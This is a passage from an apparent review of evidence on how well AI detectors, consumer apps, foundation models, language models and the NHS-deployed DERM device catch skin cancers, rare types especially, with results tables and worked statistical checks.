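Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a near-OOD test that, like Google's, withheld many diseases. The clinical photographs covered 198 categories, of which they used 40 for training and withheld the other 158. The detector starts from CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions. It compares the whole photograph, four patches and sixteen smaller patches with the names of the known diseases, and combines the results.

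The method needs no photographs of rare diseases for training. Instead, it uses small patches from images of known diseases, taken at the edge of a lesion so that they contain related tissue but little of the lesion itself. As in outlier exposure, the network is trained to make low-confidence predictions on these patches. The OOD score is based on the maximum softmax probability.

The detector separated images of the 158 withheld categories from known ones with an AUROC of 73.3%. At the threshold where it accepted 95% of the known images, it accepted 74.5% of the withheld ones. A clinic using that threshold would send about 5% of known cases to a dermatologist, but only about a quarter of the withheld ones.

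The choice of substitutes affected the AUROC, which was 70.3% with neither substitutes nor combined patches. It fell to 65.8% when Lai and colleagues took substitutes from the image background, as earlier methods did. Normal skin is easy to tell from a lesion, so learning to reject it does little to prepare a network for an unfamiliar lesion. Using both edge patches and combined patches gave the final AUROC of 73.3%.

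The same detector did better when trained on four ISIC 2019 classes (moles, melanoma, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions), with BCC, SCC, actinic keratosis and benign keratosis withheld. The AUROC was 85.8%, and the detector accepted 56.1% of the withheld images. This is also a near-OOD test, but with only four withheld classes. Some diagnoses in the ISIC images came mainly from particular sources, so the detector may have used differences in how each source's images look as well as signs of the disease.

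Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, withheld almost the opposite set. They used HAM10000, which is part of the ISIC 2019 collection, and trained on 1,535 images of lesions that do not arise from pigment cells. The unfamiliar images were the moles and melanomas. Their detector works on the features of a general-purpose network that has had no training on skin:

1. A small second network squeezes the features of known images into a shorter list of numbers and tries to rebuild the originals.
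2. For a new image, the detector subtracts the rebuilt features from the real ones. What remains is the residual.
3. It scores the residual with a Mahalanobis distance, so that an error counts for more in a direction where the rebuilding is normally accurate.

Suppose the reconstruction errors for known images have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, and the new score divides squared error by variance. A known lesion with an error of 2 in the first direction has a squared error of 4 and a score of 4/4 = 1. An unseen tumour with an error of 1 in the second direction has a squared error of 1 and a score of 1/0.04 = 25. Squared error alone would wrongly rank the known lesion as more unusual than the tumour, while the new score ranks the tumour as more unusual.

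On the skin images, this change raised the AUROC from 50.9% with plain squared error to 59.2%, the best result of the nine methods compared. The softmax score reached 49.0%. The improvement is real, but 59.2% is still too low for a clinic to rely on. Di Salvo and colleagues also report 99.98% on a far-OOD test, but that test used microscope pictures of cells and tissue, not skin.

Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *MARVEL* because they tested one detector on several kinds of unfamiliar image. They trained it on six ISIC 2019 classes, with everyday photographs as training outliers. The last column of the table shows the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepted when it accepted 95% of the known ones.

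| Unfamiliar images | What has changed | AUROC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld skin conditions | The disease (near-OOD) | 54.0% | 94.7% |
| Foot ulcers | The disease, body part and camera | 87.0% | 49.8% |
| Blurred, noisy or damaged images of known lesions | The picture quality | 96.4% | 16.3% |
| Phone photographs of skin lesions | Mainly the camera | 98.8% | 3.5% |
| Everyday objects and scenes | Everything (far-OOD) | 100% | 0% |

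The detector wrongly accepted 94.7% of images of withheld conditions, about the same as a detector that accepted 95% of images at random. This is not apparent from its average AUROC over the five tests, 87.2%. Its improvement over the strongest rival was almost entirely in the easier tests. Averaged over all five, it wrongly accepted 32.9% of unfamiliar images, compared with the rival's 45.9%, but for withheld conditions the rival's rate was 94.8%, almost the same as its own.

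The choice of training outliers is one plausible explanation, since everyday photographs don't show how one lesion differs from another. The Google team's outliers were rare skin diseases, which are much closer to the diseases the detector later has to find.

However, Anudeep and Sundaresan list melanoma among both the known and the withheld classes and leave out SCC. The result stands if this is a misprint. But if melanomas really were in both groups, no detector could tell the known ones from the withheld ones, and 54.0% would understate the detector's performance. Withheld classes were also the hardest case in their tests on retinal photographs, with an AUROC of 59.9%, which suggests that the weakness is not due only to the skin data.

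The phone photographs show many of the same diseases as the training data, so the detector's near-perfect score on them is no evidence that it would flag a cancer missing from that data and photographed with the usual camera. Flagging the phone photographs therefore helps only if the classifier is unreliable on them.

Di Salvo and colleagues, like Anudeep and Sundaresan, treat ordinary moles as an unseen condition. No real skin-screening product would leave moles out of its training data, and a network trained without them learns an unrealistic version of normal skin. Their results show that detectors can fail on withheld lesions, but the figures for a product trained on moles but not on a rare tumour could be better or worse. For the same reason, scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other. Lai's team and Di Salvo's team withheld nearly opposite sets of diseases, and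 changing which diseases are withheld can move the AUROC by more than changing the method.

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports perfect detection on a collection of skin images, with an AUROC of 100% and an FPR of zero. Its method finds the directions in which the features of known images vary most, randomly disturbs a new image's features in all the other directions, and uses the amount of movement as the score. The paper does not name the collection or the unfamiliar images, so the test could be near-OOD or something much easier, such as telling skin from furniture.

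Huang and colleagues also report two figures that cannot both be right. For a version without the disturbance, they give an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR of 42.04% at a TPR of 95%. If the TPR stays below 95% until the FPR reaches 42.04%, the AUROC can be at most 97.9%, even if the TPR then jumps to 100%. Until the researchers describe the images and explain the figures, the perfect score is not usable evidence about unseen skin diseases.

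### Why a detector notices one thing and misses another

Images that resemble the training data less are not always easier to detect. The foot ulcers differ from the known lesions in more ways than the phone photographs do, yet they were harder to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where images that resembled the training data less were harder to detect.

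In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions, using only dermoscopic images without rulers, pen marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors flagged images with ink or a colour chart. Detectors generally did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the lesions. For the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though black differs more from the colour of the lesions.

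The red and black marks might have differed in some other way, such as size or the kind of lesion beside them. To check, the team digitally changed only the charts' colour. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a lesion. They tested 40 detection methods on skin images, chest X-rays and industrial photographs, and most performed significantly worse on the dissimilar colours.

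Anthony and colleagues trace much of the problem to how distance scores weight features. Known images vary a lot in colour, so colour tends to follow directions of high variance. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, which helped MaRS pick out small, unusual errors but means that a large change of colour may add little to the score. Methods based on features lost more performance than those based on the classifier's output. Removing the colour-sensitive directions before computing the score reduced the effect for several of them.

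The skin experiments show that a detector's success with one kind of unfamiliar content is a poor guide to its success with another, even when the two differ only in colour. A hospital that tested its detector with red pen marks could get a reassuring result that would not hold for black ones. The experiments used ink and charts, so they don't measure how detectors treat tumours of different colours.

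The team also left out models such as CLIP, because their large training collections probably contain the public test images or very similar ones. Lai and colleagues' detector raises the same concern because it is built on CLIP. CLIP may have already learned from captioned pictures of a disease they withheld from the skin training, which would make the test easier than one using a truly new disease.

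Developers can also deliberately train a network to hide differences between image collections, so that a diagnosis stays the same when the camera changes. One method is adversarial training, in which the network learns features that make it hard to tell which collection a picture came from. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) audited 13 versions of such a network. The known images were dermoscopic pictures from ISIC, and the unfamiliar ones were phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection.

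The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 40%, which is worse than guessing, because phone photographs scored as more typical than the familiar images. In the versions without an extra penalty for mixing lesion and background information, the median squared distance to the nearest class was 8.57 for phone photographs and 13.50 for ISIC images. The difference was in the same direction in all 13 versions.

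Changing the score did not help much. Cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour distances gave AUROCs of 41% to 42%. Seven of the eight scores in the audit failed in the same way, and the energy score showed only an isolated upward trend as the extra penalty increased.

The features still contained information that could distinguish the two collections, though. When Tran trained a simple classifier on these features, using labelled examples from both collections, it told the two apart with an AUROC of 72% to 81%. This agrees with Balachandran's earlier results on text, documents and everyday images.

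Anudeep and Sundaresan's detector almost perfectly separated dermoscopic images from photographs in the same Brazilian collection. The two experiments used different versions of the ISIC data and different networks. Anudeep and Sundaresan's network was trained to reject outliers, whereas Tran's was trained to ignore the difference between these collections. Tran therefore tested an especially unfavourable case, and the result covers a change of source rather than a new disease. Still, it suggests that features that make a diagnosis robust to a new camera may be the wrong ones for deciding whether a picture is unfamiliar, so developers may do better to use a separate network for the OOD score.

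### Detection across skin tones

Most skin-image collections contain few patients with dark skin, so a detector trained on them may treat dark skin itself as unfamiliar. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues raised this concern in their 2021 work on unusual activations inside a network. They compared detection methods across skin tones, on unknown diseases and on images from other sources.

Guha Roy and colleagues also divided their results by skin type. For the two darkest types on the Fitzpatrick scale, V and VI, the test had only 28 cases of known conditions and 18 of unseen ones. If the AUROC in such a small group were 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The test would therefore have little chance of showing whether a detector works much worse on dark skin or equally well. Reducing the margin to five points would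 take about 150 cases of each kind.

The AUROC has another weakness here, which more patients would not fix. It measures how well the score ranks unseen cases above known ones *within* a group, but a clinic applies one threshold to everyone. Suppose 3% of patients with known conditions have dark skin, and the detector flags 40% of them but only 3.9% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as intended. The AUROC could still be identical in the two groups if the detector gave higher scores to all cases on dark skin, both known and unseen.

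For those patients the software would mostly add delay, because a dermatologist would have to review many ordinary lesions that it clears at once for everyone else. It would be more dangerous if cancers missing from the training data got lower scores on dark skin than on light skin, because the shared threshold would then miss more of them. Anthony and colleagues found that recolouring the charts was enough to change what detectors detected, which is another reason to check, although they did not vary skin colour. A useful test would therefore measure, for each skin type and at the threshold the clinic will use, how many cases of known diseases the detector flags and how many cases of unseen diseases it misses.

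## Tests of apps and general AI models on photographs of known diagnosis

Unlike researchers who withhold a disease from a classifier's training data, people who test a finished app often don't know which diseases it was trained on. They can still show it photographs of lesions with a confirmed diagnosis and count how often it calls a cancer harmless.

### Merkel cell carcinoma and melanoma without pigment

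In 2021, Lloyd Steele and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London tested two programs on photographs of known diagnosis, focusing on two rare, aggressive cancers. The 116 images showed 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, 35 melanomas without pigment, 28 seborrhoeic keratoses and 25 haemangiomas, which are harmless growths of blood vessels (HealthDay, 2021). One program was a certified medical device sold to the public as an app and advertised as able to diagnose 95% of skin cancers. The other was a research model that ranked possible diagnoses.

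The counts for the app come from esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* and the percentages it reports:

| Lesion | Images | Rated high-risk | Rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell carcinoma | 28 | 23 | 5 (17.9%) |
| Melanoma without pigment | 35 | 27 | 8 (22.9%) |
| Harmless lesions | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7%) |

The app's sensitivity for the two cancers together was 79.4% (95% confidence interval 69.3% to 89.4%), and its specificity was 37.7% (24.7% to 50.8%). The sensitivity is well below the advertised 95%, but both figures could be true. If an app caught 96% of common skin cancers and 79% of rare ones, and the rare ones made up 6% of the total, its overall sensitivity would be 95%.

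The test used too few images to estimate the miss rate for either cancer precisely. The 95% interval is about 8% to 36% for Merkel cell carcinoma and 12% to 39% for melanoma without pigment, so it is unclear from this test which cancer the app misses more often.

The app also flagged most of the harmless lesions, which makes its results on the cancers less impressive. Flagging 62% of the photographs at random would have caught about 17 of the 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, while the app caught 23. It may have detected some feature of these tumours, but much of its apparent success came from flagging most of the photographs.

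The research model's failure points more directly to a missing class. It did not put Merkel cell carcinoma among its five most likely diagnoses for any of the 28 images. Steele and colleagues suspected that it had never been trained on the disease, which is the most likely explanation. Even a model with a 10% chance of listing the tumour for each image would have had only about a 5% chance of omitting it from all 28 lists. The model could still have been useful if it ranked SCC or melanoma first, since either diagnosis would send the patient to a doctor.

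An app that reports only a level of risk can flag a type of cancer missing from its training data if the tumour looks enough like the cancers it was trained on. This may explain the 23 flagged Merkel cell carcinomas, although nobody outside the company can tell without knowing the training classes. The eight missed melanomas, by contrast, were an unusual form of a known disease.

Tests like this were very uncommon at the time. *Determining the clinical applicability of machine learning models through assessment of reporting* (2023) reviewed 114 studies of skin cancer classifiers published between January 2012 and September 2021. It classed all skin cancers except pigmented melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma as rarer. Eight studies included any of these rarer cancers, and one reported separate results for them. Readers of the other 113 could not tell how well the classifiers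 detected a rarer cancer such as Merkel cell carcinoma.

### Ten consumer apps in 2026

A much broader test of apps appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on December 1, 2026. Murad Alam of Northwestern University led the study, which included 193 patients with at least one confirmed skin lesion. The researchers used two photographs from each patient to test ten apps that were available in April 2026. Гоменюк (2026), in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1, gives the ranges:

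| Measure | Lowest app | Highest app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers and pre-cancers | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0% | 100% |

Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90% and another had a specificity of about 80%, but no app had both. Two apps detected every melanoma, but neither cleared more than 15% of the harmless lesions. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 urgent referrals, an app with 15% specificity would clear 141 of the 940 harmless lesions and send the patients with the other 799 to a dermatologist.

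One app missed all 20 melanomas confirmed by biopsy, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the app detects melanoma poorly, because an app with a true sensitivity above 17% would have had less than a 2.5% chance of missing all 20. By the same calculation, the two apps that caught all 20 could still miss up to about one melanoma in six.

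Melanoma is a known disease, so an out-of-distribution detector might not have prevented these misses. But the study suggests that consumer apps can be unreliable on the more common cancers, not only on rare ones.

Apps can also raise many false alarms on ordinary moles. Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, tested the SkinVision app on 1,204 pigmented lesions at the University Hospital of Basel. All 114 patients were at high risk of melanoma, and 59 had already had melanoma. The app rated 224 lesions (19%) high-risk. Dermatologists, who examined the patients before any software was used, thought nine of the 1,204 lesions (0.7%) were suspicious.

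Doctors removed or sampled 61 of the lesions, and six were melanomas. The app had flagged five of the six, and the dermatologists had also flagged five. With so few melanomas, Jahn and colleagues' study provides strong evidence about false alarms but only weak evidence about missed melanomas. It also provides little evidence about diseases missing from the training data, because it selected pigmented lesions, and Merkel cell carcinomas are usually pink, red or purple.

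### A model pretrained on two million skin images

One possible remedy is to train on a much wider range of skin conditions. A foundation model first learns general features from a very large collection of images, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) introduced PanDerm, which learned from more than 2 million skin images from 11 institutions. This first stage did not require diagnoses, so the model could learn from images of diseases too rare to have their own class.

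Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of PanDerm and an older convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier, against 652 physicians. This is the 1,117-case comparison mentioned earlier, published in *JAMA Dermatology* as *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*. Each physician diagnosed randomly chosen cases in sets of 100, and every answer had to be one of nine categories.

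| Reader or system | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older CNN | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a large improvement on the older network and comes within two percentage points of the experts. On the simpler question of whether a lesion is benign or malignant, *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports an AUROC of 91% for the image-only version and 78% for the physicians' combined judgement.

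The model's accuracy on that question came mainly from correctly identifying benign lesions. The image-only version had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 82%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. At that threshold, it called roughly three in ten malignant lesions benign. The average physician's sensitivity was about 65% by the same calculation, but the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity of all. A hospital that wanted to discharge patients based on the model's result would need a much more cautious threshold, which would lower the specificity.

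McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports that the cancers missed by both versions of PanDerm were often acral (on the hands or feet). Anriot and colleagues think public training collections may contain too few acral melanomas. McNulty also reports that adding ordinary photographs and patient details made the model worse, probably because it had trained on close-ups and the test photographs were taken from further away. Both explanations concern diseases already on the model's list, so more varied pictures of those diseases could help.

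In this test, PanDerm could not use anything it had learned about diseases outside the nine categories. Developers would still have to build a good out-of-distribution score, though pretraining on more diseases might make that easier.

### Two frontier language models on 200 lesions

General language models that accept images are not limited to a fixed set of classes, because they answer in text. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable models available at the time. The test used 200 lesions drawn at random from MILK10k, a public dataset. Each lesion had a biopsy result, an ordinary close-up and a dermoscopic image. Half were cancers or pre-cancers and half were harmless.

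Lynch gave each model both images and no patient history. He asked for the most likely of six diagnoses (or "unsure"), a confidence level, a second choice, and whether the patient could safely go home without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. For comparison, he took Inception v3, a CNN that Google published in 2015, and trained it further on 68,011 skin images. The table shows how many lesions of each kind the three models diagnosed correctly.

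| True diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| BCC | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| SCC, including Bowen's disease | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Ordinary mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The old network was clearly better overall, though the difference on melanoma alone could be chance. It also had an advantage because its training images came from the ISIC archive, and ISIC released the test collection too. Before training, Lynch removed the test images and every other photograph of the same lesions and patients, but the remaining training images probably included many taken in a similar way. The language models ran at their default settings with no extra training on skin.

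GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on BCC is misleading because it diagnosed BCC in 75 lesions, only 25 of which were BCCs. Another 14 were melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 also overdiagnosed actinic keratosis, choosing it 53 times when only 20 lesions had it. These mistakes would often still lead to an appointment, although a doctor might treat a suspected BCC as less urgent than a melanoma. The CNN's mistakes were more dangerous because it labelled 14 of the 30 melanomas as moles or seborrhoeic keratoses. A product would not normally act on the top diagnosis alone, and DERM has separate thresholds partly to catch melanomas like these.

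Both language models misdiagnosed one invasive melanoma on an ear as a seborrhoeic keratosis and said the patient could be discharged. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed another melanoma, which had very little pigment, as BCC with 95% confidence. Two lesions are too few to measure calibration, but they show that a model with far broader knowledge than a skin classifier can misdiagnose a common disease while expressing little or no doubt.

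### Whether an open-ended model escapes the fixed list

A language model can write "Merkel cell carcinoma" even if no developer made it a class, which is an advantage over a classifier like Steele's research model. The evidence that language models can use this advantage comes from a small test of rare diseases by Tekchandani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Dermatological Diagnosis*. They gave three models the patient's age, sex, symptoms and a written description of the skin from each of 15 published case reports, all of different rare conditions.

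| Model | Correct first diagnosis | Correct diagnosis anywhere in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

All three recognised a pale form of mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma that would be missing from most classifiers' lists, but missed a melanoma without pigment and a rare blood cancer that had appeared in the skin. Some of the wrong answers would still have led the patient to see a doctor. ChatGPT-4o suggested that the blood cancer was Merkel cell carcinoma that had spread to the skin, and that the melanoma was a very early SCC. Claude's answer for the melanoma was porokeratosis, a scaly disorder that is not cancer.

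These results may be too favourable for two reasons. The models received only a doctor's written description of features such as the lesion's colour, shape and distribution, and producing that description is a large part of the diagnostic work. The researchers also copied the descriptions word for word from open-access articles, so a model could have been trained on some of those articles, including the diagnoses.

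A model trained on text about a disease may still fail to recognise it in a picture. Lynch's models were almost certainly trained on a great deal of text about seborrhoeic keratosis, one of the most common skin growths, yet they identified only 13 and 6 of the 50. They are unlikely to do better on tumours that appear in far fewer photographs. An open-ended model is free to give the right diagnosis for these tumours, but it has been trained on too few examples to do so.

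The person writing the prompt can also restrict a general model to a fixed list of diagnoses. If Lynch had included a Merkel cell carcinoma among his lesions, his prompt would have made the models choose from the same six diagnoses as the CNN or answer "unsure". Their willingness to answer "unsure" is therefore very important.

Neither study measures that willingness for an unlisted disease. All 200 of Lynch's lesions had one of the six diagnoses, so an answer of "unsure" could only reflect doubt about which of the six it was or about the picture. Neither language model refused a case, but Tekchandani and colleagues asked for a most probable diagnosis and a list of alternatives, which pushes a model to name a disease whether or not it recognises the one shown.

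A suitable test would add lesions from outside the list and report the rate of "unsure" answers separately for listed and unlisted diseases. If the rate is 30% for both, a clinic could get the same result by sending a random 30% of patients to a dermatologist. A model with a rate of 10% for listed diseases and 60% for unlisted ones would be valuable. The test should also score the diagnoses the model does give, since mistaking a Merkel cell carcinoma for an SCC does much less harm than mistaking it for a haemangioma.

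### Mpox as a test of a new disease

Testing models on photographs of mpox could separate the effects of training on images from those of training on text. A closed-set classifier trained before the 2022 outbreak would have to label an mpox sore as the nearest disease on its list, perhaps chickenpox or herpes. A general language model with the same cut-off date would have had few photographs of mpox in its training data but plenty of text about it, so it could at least have named the disease.

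The date of the training data matters most in such a test. A model trained after the 2022 mpox outbreak may have learned from thousands of news and clinic photographs of the disease, so its success would show only that developers can add a disease once it has become common. The researcher would need a version whose training ended before the outbreak, confirmed mpox photographs from several clinics, and photographs of similar-looking infections taken at the same clinics with the same cameras. Otherwise a detector could appear to recognise an unfamiliar disease when it was responding to differences between cameras.

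Even then, mpox would be easier for a language model than a disease nobody had described. The best answer for such a disease is that the lesion fits no known condition, and a model that is good at naming rare diseases may still be poor at giving that answer. The result would also apply more to infections than to tumours, which tend to appear singly and without fever or other symptoms that could make a patient seek help.

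### What a set of photographs leaves out

Most of these tests rely on biopsies to establish the true diagnosis, so the harmless lesions in them are unusually difficult to classify. As Lynch points out, a mole that was cut out is one that worried a clinician. In the Basel study, SkinVision cleared 60% of the 55 removed or sampled lesions that were not melanomas, but 83% of the 1,129 lesions that neither the dermatologists nor two other imaging systems found suspicious. A hospital that relied on the first figure would expect more than twice as many false alarms as one that relied on the second.

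The bias may be in the opposite direction for cancers. A cancer enters a biopsy collection only if someone decided to biopsy it, so these tests probably include too few tumours that looked harmless to everyone. A second opinion from software would be most useful for those tumours. High sensitivity on biopsied cancers could therefore be too optimistic, particularly for a tumour such as Merkel cell carcinoma that can look like a harmless bump.

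The mix of lesions also affects how often a low-risk rating is wrong. In Steele's test, 13 of the app's 33 low-risk ratings (39%) were for cancers, because more than half the images were cancers. If one lesion in 1,000 were a cancer of these types and the app performed as it did in the test, about one in 1,800 low-risk ratings would be for a cancer. For every 100,000 lesions, the app would miss about 21 of the 100 cancers and rate about 62,000 harmless lesions as high-risk.

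Tests on photographs also leave out the patient's history and the other checks in their care. Merkel cell carcinomas, for example, tend to grow quickly, which a patient can report but a single photograph can't show. Someone using an app at home has none of the NHS urgent pathway's other checks, such as a GP's examination or a second read, and may decide from a low-risk rating not to see a GP. The same 17.9% miss rate could therefore mean a few days' delay on the NHS pathway but many months for someone using an app at home. Researchers have to follow real patients after the software has cleared them to find out how many diagnoses are late, as they have done to a limited extent for DERM and rare cancers.

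## Missed cancers in clinical studies and routine NHS use

Two trials compared DERM with doctors at NHS hospitals. In both, the researchers recruited patients as they came to clinic, and DERM's results did not affect anyone's care. Skin Analytics staff co-wrote both papers. The trials measured DERM's accuracy on common cancers but included almost no rare ones.

### DERM against dermatologists

*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports on DERM-003, a trial of 585 suspicious lesions at four hospitals. Clinic doctors, most of them consultants, examined each lesion in person and recorded a diagnosis. Staff also photographed each lesion through a dermatoscope lens with three different phones. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports on DERM-005, a trial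 of 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers, at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London. Its dermatologists worked remotely from photographs and the GP's letter.

| Trial and reader | Sensitivity for cancer (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: DERM, iPhone 11 | 96.0% (92.6–98.0%) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6%) |
| DERM-003: doctors in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3%) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8%) |
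| DERM-005: DERM, trial settings | 91.0% (80.9–96.3%) | 83.2% (80.3–85.9%) |
| DERM-005: DERM, settings in NHS use | 94.0% (84.7–98.1%) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4%) |
| DERM-005: remote dermatologists | 97.0% (88.7–99.5%) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1%) |

In DERM-003, DERM was about as sensitive as the doctors but wrongly flagged 55% of the lesions that were not cancer, compared with 23% for the doctors. The doctors' misdiagnoses did less harm than the table suggests, because they sent the cancers for biopsy even when they had diagnosed them as something else. This reasoning is partly circular, since the trial could not count a cancer that nobody recognised or biopsied.

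The researchers assumed from laboratory tests that DERM's true AUROC was 98% for both SCC and BCC, and they hoped to show that it was above 90%. DERM fell just short of 90% for both, though the doctors' AUROC was lower. Labels also varied with the phone used. Photographs of the same lesion from two iPhone models got the same label only 73% of the time, and agreement fell to about 60% when one phone was a Samsung.

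In DERM-005, the researchers set DERM's thresholds to match the 91.5% sensitivity they expected of dermatologists from earlier studies. DERM reached 91.0% and the dermatologists reached 97.0%, a difference of only four cancers, which could easily be chance. At the trial settings, DERM labelled one melanoma benign. The remote dermatologist had also suspected something harmless, a damaged blood vessel growth, but still referred the patient. At the thresholds used in NHS clinics, DERM flagged all eight melanomas, and the four cancers it missed were BCCs. DERM had been trained to recognise both diseases, and changing a threshold was enough to correct the missed melanoma.

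In its replies to comments on the *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, NICE points out that neither trial tested whether DERM and dermatologists are equally sensitive. The intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that DERM is worse, but the overlap doesn't prove that it is as good.

DERM-005 included no rare skin cancers, which is unsurprising. Marsden and colleagues give the yearly UK incidence as 387 skin cancers per 100,000 people, of which 3.1 are rare types and 0.62 are Merkel cell carcinoma. About one skin cancer in 125 is rare, and one in 620 is a Merkel cell carcinoma. A sample of 67 cancers has a 58% chance of containing no rare ones. DERM-003 had two unusual tumours: a neuroendocrine tumour, the group to which Merkel cell carcinoma belongs, and a mole-like growth of uncertain malignancy. DERM labelled both malignant on all three phones, which is encouraging but is little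 evidence of its miss rate.

### Routine use at two trusts

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) followed DERM in routine use in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022 (*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*). DERM assessed 10,925 of the 14,500 patients. The accuracy figures cover 8,571 lesions that had a final diagnosis and came from patients who had agreed to research. Skin Analytics replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022.

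| Version and trust | Cancers labelled as cancer | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Harmless lesions cleared (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 722 of 752 | 96.0% (94.4–97.2%) | 49.4% (47.6–51.2%) |
| A, West Suffolk | 149 of 150 | 99.3% (96.3–99.9%) | 40.7% (35.8–45.7%) |
| B, Birmingham | 178 of 180 | 98.9% (96.0–99.7%) | 73.4% (71.4–75.4%) |
| B, West Suffolk | 68 of 68 | 100% (94.7–100%) | 70.1% (65.4–74.4%) |

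Version B cleared far more harmless lesions than version A, with no sign that it missed more cancers. The two cancers missing from its Birmingham figure were BCCs that it classified as Bowen's disease, so a dermatologist still decided both cases.

Very little of this evidence concerns dark skin. DERM assessed 159 lesions on skin types V and VI, and 94 of them had a final diagnosis. The only cancer among these was a BCC, which DERM referred, but one case is too few to estimate sensitivity. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 harmless lesions in this group (44%).

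In a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) argue that the sensitivity figures are unreliable. Their main evidence is that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell between the two software versions, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software should not change how many patients have cancer. If the earlier rates had continued, the two trusts would have recorded about 460 more cancers during the version B period.

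Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers collected the data. A different mix of patients could explain part of the fall in the cancer rate. Version B ran from April to October, and NHS referrals for suspected skin cancer surge in summer, but only a very unusual season would halve the cancer rate in Birmingham. Most of the missing results probably belong to patients DERM had referred, and adding those would not lower its sensitivity. Some may belong to patients it had recommended for discharge, which makes the near-perfect figures for version B less certain than their intervals suggest.

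The commentary also objects that the study's count of harmless lesions leaves out odd-looking moles, which are hard to tell from melanoma in the clinic. In Birmingham, version B classed only 78 of 193 such moles (40%) as non-malignant, so the 73.4% figure overstates how well DERM recognises these moles as harmless.

### Nineteen rare cancers

Thomas and colleagues counted 19 rare skin cancers in DERM's routine use, the largest published group. They included trichilemmal carcinoma (which starts in a hair follicle), sarcoma of the deeper skin, atypical fibroxanthoma (a tumour of sun-damaged skin) and marginal zone lymphoma. None of these has its own class in DERM. Merkel cell carcinoma is not among the types they name.

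| Version | Rare cancers | Labelled melanoma or SCC | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 19 | 16 | 3 |

Two of the three cancers labelled benign were melanoma deposits beneath the skin that had caused no change on the surface. A review panel later decided that these patients should not have gone through the service. The third cancer was a marginal zone lymphoma that had visibly changed the skin.

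The miss rate is 3 in 19, or 15.8%, with an exact 95% interval from 3.4% to 39.6%. If the true rate were 3.4%, the chance of three or more misses would be only 2.5%, and if it were 39.6%, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%. These results are therefore consistent with DERM missing anywhere from about one rare cancer in 30 to two in five. Excluding the two deep deposits, the miss rate is 1 in 17, or 5.9%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 28.7%.

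Version A still did better than chance, catching 13 of its 16 rare cancers. It also flagged 52% of harmless lesions, and flagging lesions at random at that rate would have caught about eight of the cancers.

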